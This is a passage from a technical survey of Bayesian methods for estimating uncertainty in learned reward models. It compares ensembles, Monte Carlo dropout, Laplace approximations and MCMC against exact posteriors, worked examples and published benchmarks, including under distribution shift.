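3. Score each response with all K models.
4. Treat the K scores as equally likely draws from the posterior. Their mean is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation is the estimated uncertainty.

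An ensemble of K members approximates the posterior with K points of probability 1/K each, so it assigns no probability beyond its outermost members. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander, 2022) describes this approximation as a mixture of K normal distributions, each narrowed to a point.

The memory and compute an ensemble needs depend on how much of the network its members share. A common way to reduce both is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) reports that rank-8 adapters leave about 6 million parameters to train in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Freezing the whole backbone and training only small heads on its final embedding takes even less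 memory and compute.

| Kind of ensemble | What developers train K times | Cost of scoring a response | What all members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining seeds | The whole network, from scratch | K full passes | Architecture and data |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | The whole network, after pretraining | K full passes | The pretrained starting point |
| LoRA | An adapter and a head | K full passes, with one copy of the backbone | The pretrained weights |
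| Small heads | A head | One full pass and K small ones | Every feature |

The more the members of an ensemble share, the less of the posterior they can represent. Training separate heads on one frozen backbone leaves out all uncertainty about the features. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model with different seeds leaves out uncertainty about what pretraining learned. Including that uncertainty takes a separate pretraining run for each of the K members, which few developers can afford.

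Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* that an ensemble generally does not sample from the true posterior. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Bayesian methods for adapters, states that in principle it does. Wild and colleagues consider gradient descent from random starting points on a loss with many local minima. The probability that a member ends up in a given minimum equals the share of starting points that lead there, regardless of the posterior probability around that minimum. If the region around one minimum holds 90% of the posterior but only half of the starting points lead there, a large ensemble gives that region a weight of 50%. Each member also converges to the minimum itself, so the ensemble does not capture the posterior's spread around it.

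In the five-rater example, the loss has only one minimum. Every ensemble member ends at 2.13 whatever its seed, so the ensemble's standard deviation is 0 instead of 1.24. The same happens with any linear head trained to convergence with weight decay, because its loss also has a single minimum. Adapters and multi-layer heads have many minima, so ensemble members can differ.

Bootstrapping adds variety by training each member on a random resample of the comparisons. It doesn't help here, because a resample of five identical votes is the same five votes. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out this weakness: bootstrapping has no source of uncertainty other than the observed data. Their remedy gives each member a random function of its own:

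1. Resample the data or add noise to it.
2. Draw a random function from a prior, for example a randomly initialised network, and freeze it.
3. Train a second network so that the sum of the two fits the data.

Where data is plentiful, the trained networks cancel the differences between the frozen ones. Elsewhere the differences remain, so the ensemble members disagree. Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure produces exact posterior samples for linear models with Gaussian noise.

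The guarantee does not hold for votes, because they are not Gaussian. In the five-rater example, a very large ensemble of this type has a standard deviation of 0.79 and a 5% quantile of 1.23, while the exact quantile is 0.59. The ensemble is still overconfident because resampling adds no noise to unanimous votes. The multi-layer heads in *RewardUQ* use a similar method. A penalty keeps each head near its own random initial weights, which acts as a random prior but adds no noise to the data.

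Another approach adds a repulsion term that stops ensemble members from collapsing into the same minimum. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) lists versions that push apart the weights, features, input gradients or outputs. Developers still often use plain ensembles. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as the best method in practice for large models, although they are not guaranteed to cover the posterior.

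### Dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting by setting a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. It scores the same response T times, each with a new random mask, and takes the mean and variance of the scores. This requires no additional training if the network already uses dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave the procedure a Bayesian reading. They approximate the posterior over each layer's weight matrix W with a distribution q of the form

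W = M · diag(z₁, z₂, …), where each zⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" interprets dropout as variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the best member of a simple family of distributions. Each member q is a distribution over weight matrices, formed by multiplying a matrix M of trainable weights by a diagonal matrix of random zeros and ones. Each zero removes one unit's contribution. The paper shows that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the KL divergence from q to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model built from layers of random functions.

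For a reward model, each mask defines one complete reward function, so a policy-level risk measure requires the same masks for every response. The amount of compute depends on where the masks are applied. Samplawski and colleagues apply dropout to the adapters and run the entire network ten times. The dropout model in *RewardUQ* masks only the final embedding, so the backbone runs only once. That model uses an implicit reward, which measures how much more probable a response becomes after a language model is fine-tuned on the comparisons.

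The weakness of dropout is that the developer's choice of drop rate largely determines the spread. In the five-rater example with one weight, if the weight decay matches the prior, training again gives a weight of 2.13. With a drop rate of 10%, the lead is 0 with probability 10% and 2.13 with probability 90%, so its 5% quantile is 0. With a drop rate of 4% and the same votes, the 5% quantile would be 2.13. A real network has many units and a smoother distribution, but its masks are also independent of the data.

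Osband and colleagues also prove a lemma, which they call "somewhat contrived", that if the drop rate and the regulariser stay fixed, duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. A true posterior would narrow if the copies were counted as new observations. In the one-weight model, the problem remains even when weight decay weakens as data accumulate, as the variational reading requires. If 4 of 5 raters prefer response 1, the exact posterior standard deviation is about 1, and if 400 of 500 do, it is about 0.1. With properly scaled weight decay, the dropout standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 0.41, because the weight gets larger and the drop rate stays the same.

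A larger network can learn to be insensitive to its dropout masks where data are dense, but this is not guaranteed. Later methods also learn the drop rate from the data, which improves the approximation in the limit, though Osband and colleagues note that the rate of improvement is not guaranteed. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) found that, in small regression problems, the spread of dropout predictions was nearly the same in regions with and without data.

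Dropout also tends to miss parts of the posterior. All of its masked networks come from a single training run, and Balabanov and colleagues describe such methods as sampling one mode (one peak of the posterior). The KL divergence from q to the posterior heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has little, but hardly penalises it for missing a region where the posterior has some. This makes q a poor choice for estimating a tail. Balabanov and colleagues train several dropout networks independently and combine them to cover more than one mode.

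### Laplace

The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution to the posterior around its highest point. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, a review with an accompanying software library, describe the steps:

1. Train the model as usual with weight decay. The result, θ_MAP, is the most probable set of parameters under a normal prior.
2. Compute the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ_MAP. It measures how sharply the fit worsens in each direction.
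3. Use H⁻¹ as the covariance matrix. Directions with little curvature get a large variance.

In the five-rater example, each vote adds σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) = 0.095 to the curvature at the peak, and the prior adds 1/4. So H is 5 × 0.095 + 0.25 = 0.725, and the standard deviation is 1/√0.725, or 1.17. The table compares this normal distribution with the exact posterior in the tail that matters for each response.

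| | Exact | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lead of response 1 | 2.45 | 2.13 |
| Standard deviation | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| Response 1's lead, 5% quantile | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Response 1's lead, CVaR at 5% | 0.21 | −0.29 |
| Response 2's lead, 5% quantile | −4.65 | −4.06 |
| Response 2's lead, CVaR at 5% | −5.34 | −4.55 |
| Probability that response 2 is better | 1.1% | 3.5% |

The standard deviations differ by only 6%, but the Laplace approximation is a normal distribution and has no skew. It therefore puts too much probability on low rewards for the response that won every comparison, and too little for the one that lost. This error would affect an agent that looks only at the low-reward tail more than one that uses the mean and standard deviation.

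For a language model, the cheapest version puts a linear head on a frozen backbone. With z for the final embedding of a prompt and response, the reward is r = θᵀz, and *RewardUQ* gives the Hessian as

H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ, with w = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)),

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, Δ is the predicted gap between their scores, and λ is the inverse of the prior variance. The standard deviation of the reward is

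u(x, y) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025), the head has about 512 parameters, so H has some 260,000 entries and is small enough to compute exactly. The weights w depend on the current parameters, so every update of the model requires a new sum over the data. *RewardUQ* leaves the weights out to avoid this computation. Since w is never above 1/4, each comparison then counts at least four times as much as it should. In the five-rater example, this would reduce the standard deviation from 1.17 to 0.44. Multiplying every u by a constant can correct the average width, but not the relative weight of clear and ambiguous comparisons.

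H contains only differences between embeddings, but z is the embedding of a single response, so u can include uncertainty that doesn't affect the comparison between two responses. If the five raters compared the earlier pair with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the weight on the shared feature would keep its prior standard deviation of 2. Then u would be 2.32 for response 1 and 2.0 for response 2, although the standard deviation of the gap between their rewards would be only 1.17. The formula gives 1.17 if z₁ − z₂ replaces z.

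A more serious limitation is that a frozen backbone's features carry no uncertainty. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes the last-layer approximation as a normal distribution over the head multiplied by a point mass on all earlier layers, so u depends on a response only through z. If the backbone gives a correct proof and a persuasive but wrong proof nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same reward and u, even if raters have seen thousands of correct proofs and no wrong ones. The method detects that a response is novel only when the novelty shifts z in a direction that the comparisons have rarely covered. In a direction they have never covered, H equals λ and the uncertainty comes entirely from the prior.

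Applying Laplace to the adapters relaxes this restriction, since they change the inner layers as well. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues replace the network with its tangent at θ_MAP:

r(x, y; θ) ≈ r(x, y; θ_MAP) + gᵀ(θ − θ_MAP), so the standard deviation is √(gᵀΣg).

Here g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights, and Σ is the approximate covariance of those weights. Researchers commonly find that this tangent gives better predictions than sampling weights from the normal distribution and running the full network. For 6 million parameters, H would have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues treat each layer separately, which discards correlations between layers, and approximate each layer's block of H by a product of two smaller matrices. One of these is still 4,096 by 4,096 for many layers, so they compress it further. They choose λ by maximising an estimate of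 the probability of the training data, which requires no validation set.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues later applied the method to a Bradley-Terry reward model in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), giving each response a normal distribution centred on its ordinary score. The method needs only one trained model, but Samplawski and colleagues found that its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of any other method they tested. They also found that it was slower than a plain adapter, even though it doesn't need repeated passes.

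Even this version covers only a small part of the possible networks. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that when only the matrix A is uncertain, the distribution over the full weights is degenerate, meaning it has zero variance in most directions. For a rank-8 adapter on a layer with 4,096 outputs, every sampled change to the output lies in the same 8-dimensional subspace.

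A single normal distribution also misses other modes. In the earlier example, where two of ten members scored response A far below the rest, a Laplace approximation centred on a network from the majority would miss the minority. An ensemble of Laplace approximations could cover both if the method of combining them preserved the differences between members. Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper instead averages the members' rewards as if they were independent, dividing the sum of their variances by n², where n is the number of members. For five members with a variance of 1 each, this gives 0.2, however much their scores differ. That is the variance of an average of independent errors, but if each member represents a different plausible region of the posterior, the total variance should be 1 plus the variance of the members' scores.

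### Markov chain Monte Carlo

MCMC makes a random walk through the parameters that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the usual standard of accuracy for neural networks. It treats the parameters as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is U(θ), the negative log posterior:

1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Simulate its motion over the landscape for many small steps, using the gradient of U.
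3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, e^(−ΔE)), where ΔE is the change in total energy caused by errors in the simulation. Otherwise stay at the starting point.
4. Record the position and repeat.

An MCMC chain that runs long enough reproduces the posterior, including its skew and all its modes. In the five-rater example, the standard error of the 5% quantile would be about 0.2 with 100 independent draws and 0.02 with 10,000. Successive positions in a chain are correlated, so the chain needs more steps than that to reach the same precision.

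HMC takes too much computation to be practical for a full language model. With 62,000 comparisons, about the size of a popular public dataset, and 50 gradient steps per proposal, a thousand proposals would need 50,000 passes over the data through billions of parameters. For a linear head with 512 parameters, a developer can run the backbone once and store the embeddings. Each gradient then takes tens of millions of multiplications, and the whole run would take minutes on a modern GPU. Balabanov and colleagues ran four chains of 2,000 samples each for a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, a scale at which HMC is easy. The largest networks sampled with HMC in the work they cite are image classifiers, which took an exceptional amount of computing.

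Stochastic-gradient versions lower the cost of a step by estimating the gradient from a small batch of data. The simplest, Langevin dynamics, is ordinary gradient descent with added noise:

θ ← θ − η · ∇U(θ) + √(2η) · ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is a vector of standard normal noise. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) regards this noise, which plain ensembles lack, as crucial for sampling from the true posterior. In practice, most implementations omit the accept-or-reject step, and the batches add noise of their own, so a finite step size leaves some bias.

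A chain can also fail to mix, never moving from one mode to another. Wild and colleagues show this with 20 particles on a landscape with 2,000 valleys. Sixteen particles each ended up alone in a valley, and most stayed in the first valley they entered, whether or not the method added noise. With so few particles and so many valleys, Langevin dynamics gave nearly the same result as a plain ensemble. Wild and colleagues know of no proven convergence rate for posteriors with as many modes as those in deep learning.

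A linear head with a normal prior does not have this problem, because its posterior has only one peak. MCMC then captures the skew that Laplace misses, with little extra computation. But like last-layer Laplace, it still ignores uncertainty in the backbone's features.

### Predicted spread and posterior spread

Some reward models output a mean and a variance, or a set of quantiles, for each response, and these can be mistaken for a posterior. If a network learns to predict the distribution of raters' scores, its variance estimates how much raters disagree, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

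Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference between a posterior and a predicted distribution of outcomes with a coin that lands heads n times and tails n times. As n grows, the posterior for the probability of heads narrows around one half. A model trained to predict the distribution of outcomes puts half of its probability on heads and half on tails, however large n is.

The same holds for rewards. Suppose half of all raters give a response 0 points and the other half give it 2. After ten thousand ratings, a well-trained mean-variance model still predicts a standard deviation of 1, while the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of about 0.01. CVaR at 5% is 0 for the predicted distribution and 0.98 for the posterior. The lower number could help a developer who wants to protect the least satisfied raters, but it does not measure the risk that the reward model is wrong.

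The confusion is most dangerous on unfamiliar responses, where a single trained network extrapolates the variance as well as the mean. The predicted variance can then be too small for the same reason that the predicted mean is wrong. An ensemble of mean-variance models can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but it measures the epistemic part by the spread of its members' means, which has all the weaknesses of an ensemble.

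Calling a predicted distribution a posterior does not solve the problem. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a network that reads N example comparisons in its prompt and outputs a Beta distribution for the probability that one response beats another. The distribution has a mean and a concentration, and a higher concentration makes it narrower. They prove that for a single observed preference, the training loss is lowest when the concentration is

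α₀ + β₀ + N/λ,

where α₀ and β₀ describe the prior and λ is the weight of a penalty for departing from it. With a uniform prior (α₀ = β₀ = 1) and four examples, this is 6 for λ = 1 and 42 for λ = 0.1, both settings that they tried. The standard deviation of the predicted probability falls from 0.14 to 0.02 with no change in the data. The theorem treats the outputs for each pair as free, whereas a real network shares its parameters and may give some pairs a lower concentration than others. But the loss covers only training pairs, so it doesn't directly teach the network to be less certain about pairs unlike them.

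## How the approximations compare with the exact posterior, and how they behave on unfamiliar inputs

With one unknown, we can compute the exact posterior and measure how far Laplace or dropout departs from it. For a whole network, the closest we can get to the exact posterior is a very long HMC run. The few groups with enough computing power for such a run used small image and text classifiers, so their results apply to reward models only where the same causes are present.

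The experiments test whether a method that needs less computation gives about the same predictions as the exact posterior, and whether the exact posterior itself predicts well on inputs unlike its training data. These questions are separate because a method can predict better than the exact posterior on unfamiliar inputs by approximating it poorly.

### Distance from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues carried out the largest run in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). Their main network was a 20-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, trained on 40,960 images. Full-batch HMC computes every gradient on the whole training set, and each sample took about 70,000 gradients, so they divided the work among 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the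 next 240. This took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

They then trained methods that need less computation on the same images and measured their distance from HMC. Agreement is the percentage of test images on which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is the average probability that the two place on different classes, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. The first row of the table compares one HMC chain with the other two, which shows how much HMC's predictions vary between chains. The corrupted images cover 16 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

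| Method | Agreement, clean / corrupted (%) | Total variation, clean / corrupted | Accuracy, clean / corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 94.0 / 86.0 | 0.074 / 0.133 | 89.6 / 70.9 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, best version | 92.7 / 80.9 | 0.099 / 0.194 | 89.6 / 76.4 |
| Langevin dynamics | 91.5 / 78.0 | 0.110 / 0.214 | 89.3 / 78.8 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 91.5 / 79.3 | 0.115 / 0.220 | 88.5 / 77.0 |
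| Mean-field variational | 88.8 / 75.5 | 0.136 / 0.245 | 86.5 / 75.4 |
| Single network | 85.5 / 72.0 | 0.190 / 0.334 | 83.4 / 71.0 |

The ensemble came about as close to HMC as Langevin dynamics did, although the ensemble, unlike Langevin dynamics, isn't designed to sample from the posterior. Mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate normal distribution to each weight, was further from HMC than either. Every method was nearly twice as far from HMC on corrupted images as on clean ones. The HMC chains also differed more from one another on corrupted images, so part of the increase comes from variation in HMC itself.

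This comparison omits Laplace and dropout, but Balabanov and colleagues later compared ensembles of dropout networks with the same HMC samples. With 50 networks and one random mask each, agreement with HMC on clean images was 94.1% and total variation was 0.080, about the same as between HMC chains. On corrupted images the figures were 83.1% and 0.164, closer to HMC than any method in the table that takes less compute than HMC. However, they tuned the drop rate to match HMC's results, and nobody training a reward model has an HMC run to tune against.

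Both measures compare predictions averaged over all members or samples. Averaging hides how much the individual predictions differ, so neither measure gives much information about the spread of a posterior.

Balabanov and colleagues measured spread in their small test problem, where the inputs are points on a plane. They used mutual information, the part of the predictive uncertainty that comes from disagreement between samples. On a square ten times as wide as the familiar region, the average error of an ordinary ensemble's mutual information was roughly three to seven times as large as inside the familiar region. The ensemble had 1,024 members, so having too few members can't explain the larger error. Some of the increase may be because there is more disagreement to estimate outside the familiar region.

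### Whether the chains explored the posterior

Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with a standard diagnostic that compares the variance of the pooled chains with the variance within each chain. A value near 1 means the chains cover the same range of values. The diagnostic was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% of those from a network that classified film reviews. But it was very high for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling from different regions of weight space. The researchers acknowledge that all the chains could, in theory, have missed a region holding most of the posterior.

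Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* that even state-of-the-art inference with impractical amounts of computing does not represent the posterior faithfully. However, Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) found in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* that Markov chains that had not converged in weight space could still give highly accurate predictions for small classifiers.

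The table is reasonable evidence about how close the methods come to the posterior's mean prediction, but weak evidence about the posterior's tails. If the chains miss a region with 5% of the posterior probability, no averaged class probability can be off by more than five percentage points, but that region could contain the entire tail that CVaR at 5% averages over.

Across four inference methods and eight datasets, Sharma and colleagues also found no systematic benefit from giving every weight a distribution rather than only some. This is encouraging for methods that confine the posterior to an adapter or a few layers, although it, too, concerns predictive performance.

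### The exact posterior under distribution shift

HMC was at least as accurate as any alternative on clean images but did worst on corrupted ones, where its accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble, and no better than a single network's. The gap was larger for some individual corruptions. On the most heavily pixelated images, a single network classified 69% correctly and the HMC average only 44%.

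Approximations closer to HMC also tended to be less accurate on corrupted images. The best stochastic-gradient sampler was closer to HMC than plain Langevin dynamics was, but it was less accurate on these images. Balabanov and colleagues' dropout ensembles were closer to HMC than their ordinary ensembles, but their accuracy on corrupted images was 76.3%, compared with 78.5% for the ordinary ensembles.

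*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the failure to directions that the training data never constrain. Its simplest case is a dataset of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so its weight is always multiplied by 0 and has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the weight's posterior is identical to its prior, and each posterior sample gives it an arbitrary value. This is harmless while the corners are black, but when a test image has a bright corner, the weight adds noise to the next layer. The same holds for any combination of inputs that is constant throughout the training data.

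A calculation for one hidden unit shows how this can distort the average. Suppose the unit outputs its total input if positive and 0 otherwise, its other inputs sum to 0, and the weight on the corner pixel has a standard normal prior. The pixel now takes the value 3. A conventionally trained network has a weight of 0 there, because weight decay removes weights that do not help, so its unit still outputs 0. Across the posterior, the unit's output has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.75. In a linear model, the standard deviation would have been 3 but the mean would have stayed at 0, which is why linear models mostly avoid the loss of accuracy.

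Ensembles avoid this problem because their members are trained conventionally, with weight decay that pulls any weights the data don't constrain towards 0. Without weight decay, those weights would stay at their random initial values. With it, all the members ignore an unfamiliar feature, so their predictions agree when one appears. This is appropriate when the feature is noise in the corner of an image, but not when it is a feature of an answer that matters to people and never varied in the comparisons, because the ensemble would show no disagreement about it. Ensembles with random prior functions, or with heads anchored to their random initial weights, deliberately keep the spread that weight decay removes.

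So the exact posterior can still be a useful guide for a cautious agent, despite its poor accuracy. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also tested how well each method's confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from images in other datasets. The score is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a random image from the other dataset. For photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.88 and the ensemble 0.85. For photographs of other kinds of object, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialised detector did better than both, scoring 0.99 on the house numbers and 0.88 on the other objects.

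If the posterior keeps its spread on unfamiliar inputs, the prior determines how cautious the agent is. In the linear version of the example, CVaR at 5% is −6.2 if the weight's prior standard deviation is 1 and −12.4 if it is 2, and no amount of training data of the same kind can determine which is right. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging* proposes a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made the posterior competitive with ensembles on most kinds of shift, though it still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. But it assumes that unseen directions don't matter, and for a learned reward that assumption would also remove the spread that warns of unfamiliar inputs. The choice of prior matters more with small datasets, because they leave more directions unconstrained. The researchers found that the posterior can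 then do worse than a single network even without a deliberate shift.

### Cold posteriors

The exact posterior may also predict poorly on familiar inputs. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from

p_T(θ | D) ∝ p(θ | D)^(1/T),

where θ stands for the weights and T is a temperature. T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, and a lower, "cold" temperature concentrates it around the best-fitting weights. Setting T to 0.1 amounts to counting every observation ten times and sharpening the prior to match. On CIFAR-10, samples at T = 1 predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, while temperatures below 0.1 improved predictions significantly. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

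Cooling has a large effect on the tail. In the example of five raters who all prefer response 1, T = 0.1 reduces the standard deviation of that response's lead from 1.24 to about 0.37 and raises the 5% quantile from 0.59 to about 1.6. A developer who chose T to maximize average accuracy could also remove most of the bad tail.

Wenzel and colleagues looked for a cause in the sampler, the likelihood and the prior. The sampler passed their diagnostics. On small artificial problems it matched HMC, and T = 1 gave the best predictions. The prior seemed a more likely cause because networks drawn from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes, but changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect.

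Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attributed the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) recounts the explanation that augmentation, as usually implemented, undercounts the data and makes the likelihood too weak, and that cooling compensates for this. The correct count is unclear because ten copies of a photograph are not ten independent observations. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) discusses this difficulty, which leaves the augmented model without a clean likelihood.

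Augmentation does not fully explain why cold posteriors perform better. Wenzel and colleagues' text network had a clean likelihood and still performed better at temperatures below 1. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found T = 1 best for accuracy on the same task, but they used HMC and a prior variance of 1/40 instead of 1, and either change might account for the difference. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) found that augmentation slightly reduced the effect on radio galaxy images, the opposite of what we would expect if augmentation caused it.

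Curated labels are another possible cause, and the most directly relevant to human feedback. Benchmark builders often keep only the images that several people labelled the same way, so each label stands for several votes. If a dataset recorded five raters' unanimous choice as a single label, the likelihood would include only one of the five votes, and raising it to the fifth power would restore the correct posterior. For this reason, preference datasets that keep only the pairs on which raters agree may need some cooling, but datasets with one noisy vote per pair would not.

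*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* concludes that the cold posterior effect has several causes, which all seem to involve underfitting or an overestimate of the aleatoric uncertainty in the training data. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) makes the stronger claim that the effect never occurs without underfitting and also implies a flaw in the likelihood, the prior or both. On either account, the problem is largely model error, which a better sampler would not fix.

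### Comparisons on shifted data since 2019

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern for testing these methods under distribution shift, and Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues later reused their 16 image corruptions. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) reports that ensembles consistently outperformed the other methods in the 2019 study. It adds that last-layer Laplace has since matched the calibration of ensembles with negligible overhead, and that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), also lists underestimated uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs as a drawback of dropout.

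Ensembles and Laplace can also be combined by placing a local normal distribution around each ensemble member. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* tested this on images, film reviews and molecules, using 30 trained networks for each combination of dataset and architecture. It ranked five methods by the average log probability they gave to the correct answers on familiar data. For single networks, adding last-layer Laplace improved the average rank from 4.6 to 3.1. With 20 members, the plain ensemble did better, with an average rank of 2.2 against 3.4 with Laplace. Shrinking the local distributions almost always improved the score.

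The ensembles with local distributions remained slightly better at detecting unfamiliar data, though the best method varied with the dataset and network. Tuning for familiar data therefore favours removing local spread, even though it helps slightly with detection. A developer who selects a posterior approximation by its held-out log probability would probably make the same tradeoff unintentionally.

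The most relevant recent test is the Bayesian Adaptation Gym, because it applies dropout, Laplace, ensembles and other methods to adapters on large pretrained models. Samplawski and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about medical scans, then added increasing noise to the scans. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, they measured the entropy of the wrong answers, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over several options. Plain adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while Laplace and three methods that place a normal distribution on adapter weights were much less confident.

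Temperature scaling was competitive with these methods, although it has no posterior. It divides a model's scores by one constant, chosen on validation data, before turning them into probabilities. This can make a classifier less overconfident, but it would be useless for choosing between responses by reward, because dividing every reward by the same constant leaves the ranking unchanged and produces no disagreement between reward estimates to be cautious about. High entropy on unfamiliar inputs is therefore a weak test of whether a posterior is useful for choosing responses.

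In their second test, Samplawski and colleagues had each method decide which examples to learn from. Starting with 10 labelled examples of a task that matches plots to equations, each method repeatedly chose 10 more. The Bayesian methods picked the examples on which their samples disagreed most, and the others picked those with the highest entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace ended up with better predicted probabilities than the plain adapters. Ensembles did well, and dropout did about as well as a more elaborate method that had beaten it in earlier calibration tests. Laplace had given suitably uncertain answers on noisy scans, but its uncertainty was less useful for choosing data. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that it did badly here because so few examples give a poor estimate of the Hessian.

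In a separate test that varied the size of the training set, Bayesian methods had a clear advantage when data were scarce, but it disappeared as the sets grew. A reward model may have plenty of comparisons overall but very few that are relevant to a new type of response.

Rankings also change between datasets within a single study. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared ordinary ensembles, dropout and BatchEnsemble on shifted tabular data. BatchEnsemble is an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. Epistemic uncertainty was highest with the ordinary ensemble on census records, with BatchEnsemble on breast cancer data, and with dropout on speech sounds. A developer therefore can't assume that the method with the highest uncertainty on one kind of shift will also have the highest on another.

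### Joint predictions

As with the two coins, a model can match the posterior on each response alone and still be wrong about several together, and the error can be large in the bad tail. Suppose that under half of the posterior, each of ten similar responses is good with probability 90%, and under the other half, with probability 10%. The chance that at most one of the ten is good is 37% under the posterior, but only 1% under a single network that outputs 50% for each and treats them as independent.

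*The Neural Testbed* measures this kind of error on artificial problems. A random neural network generates the labels for points on a plane, and each method trains on some of them. The method's score is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and its predictions, so lower is better. The researchers scored labels one at a time and in groups of ten.

| Method | One label | Ten labels together |
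|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods were nearly equal when predicting single labels. When predicting ten labels jointly, ordinary ensembles and dropout were no better than a single network, while ensembles with random prior functions reduced the error by about a quarter. The two kinds of ensemble differ mainly in their members' predictions between data points. Little makes the predictions of ordinary members differ there, so their average behaves much like one network. Prior functions give each member its own consistent predictions across a whole region, as joint prediction requires. The benefit was largest when data were scarce. MCMC did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation, even for this toy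 problem. The test did not include Laplace.

In simple problems where an agent learns by trying actions, *The Neural Testbed* found that rewards were highly correlated with the quality of joint predictions but not significantly correlated with the quality of single predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) also reports a close link between joint predictions and performance. *Epistemic Neural Networks* reports that attaching a small network with a prior function to an ordinary network gave better joint predictions than the ensembles, with less computation.

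### Averages, detection and tails

Most of these comparisons score averages. An approximation can do well on them and still have the wrong 5% quantile.

| Study | What the researchers scored | What the score can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues | Agreement, total variation, accuracy, detection | Error in the average prediction; recognition of unfamiliar images |
| Balabanov and colleagues | The same, plus mutual information | Also the average error in disagreement |
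| *On Local Posterior Structure* | Log probability, calibration, detection | Average fit; recognition of unfamiliar inputs |
| Samplawski and colleagues | Log probability, entropy, choice of data | Average fit; usefulness of disagreement |
| *The Neural Testbed* | Divergence for one and ten labels | Average fit, including shared errors |

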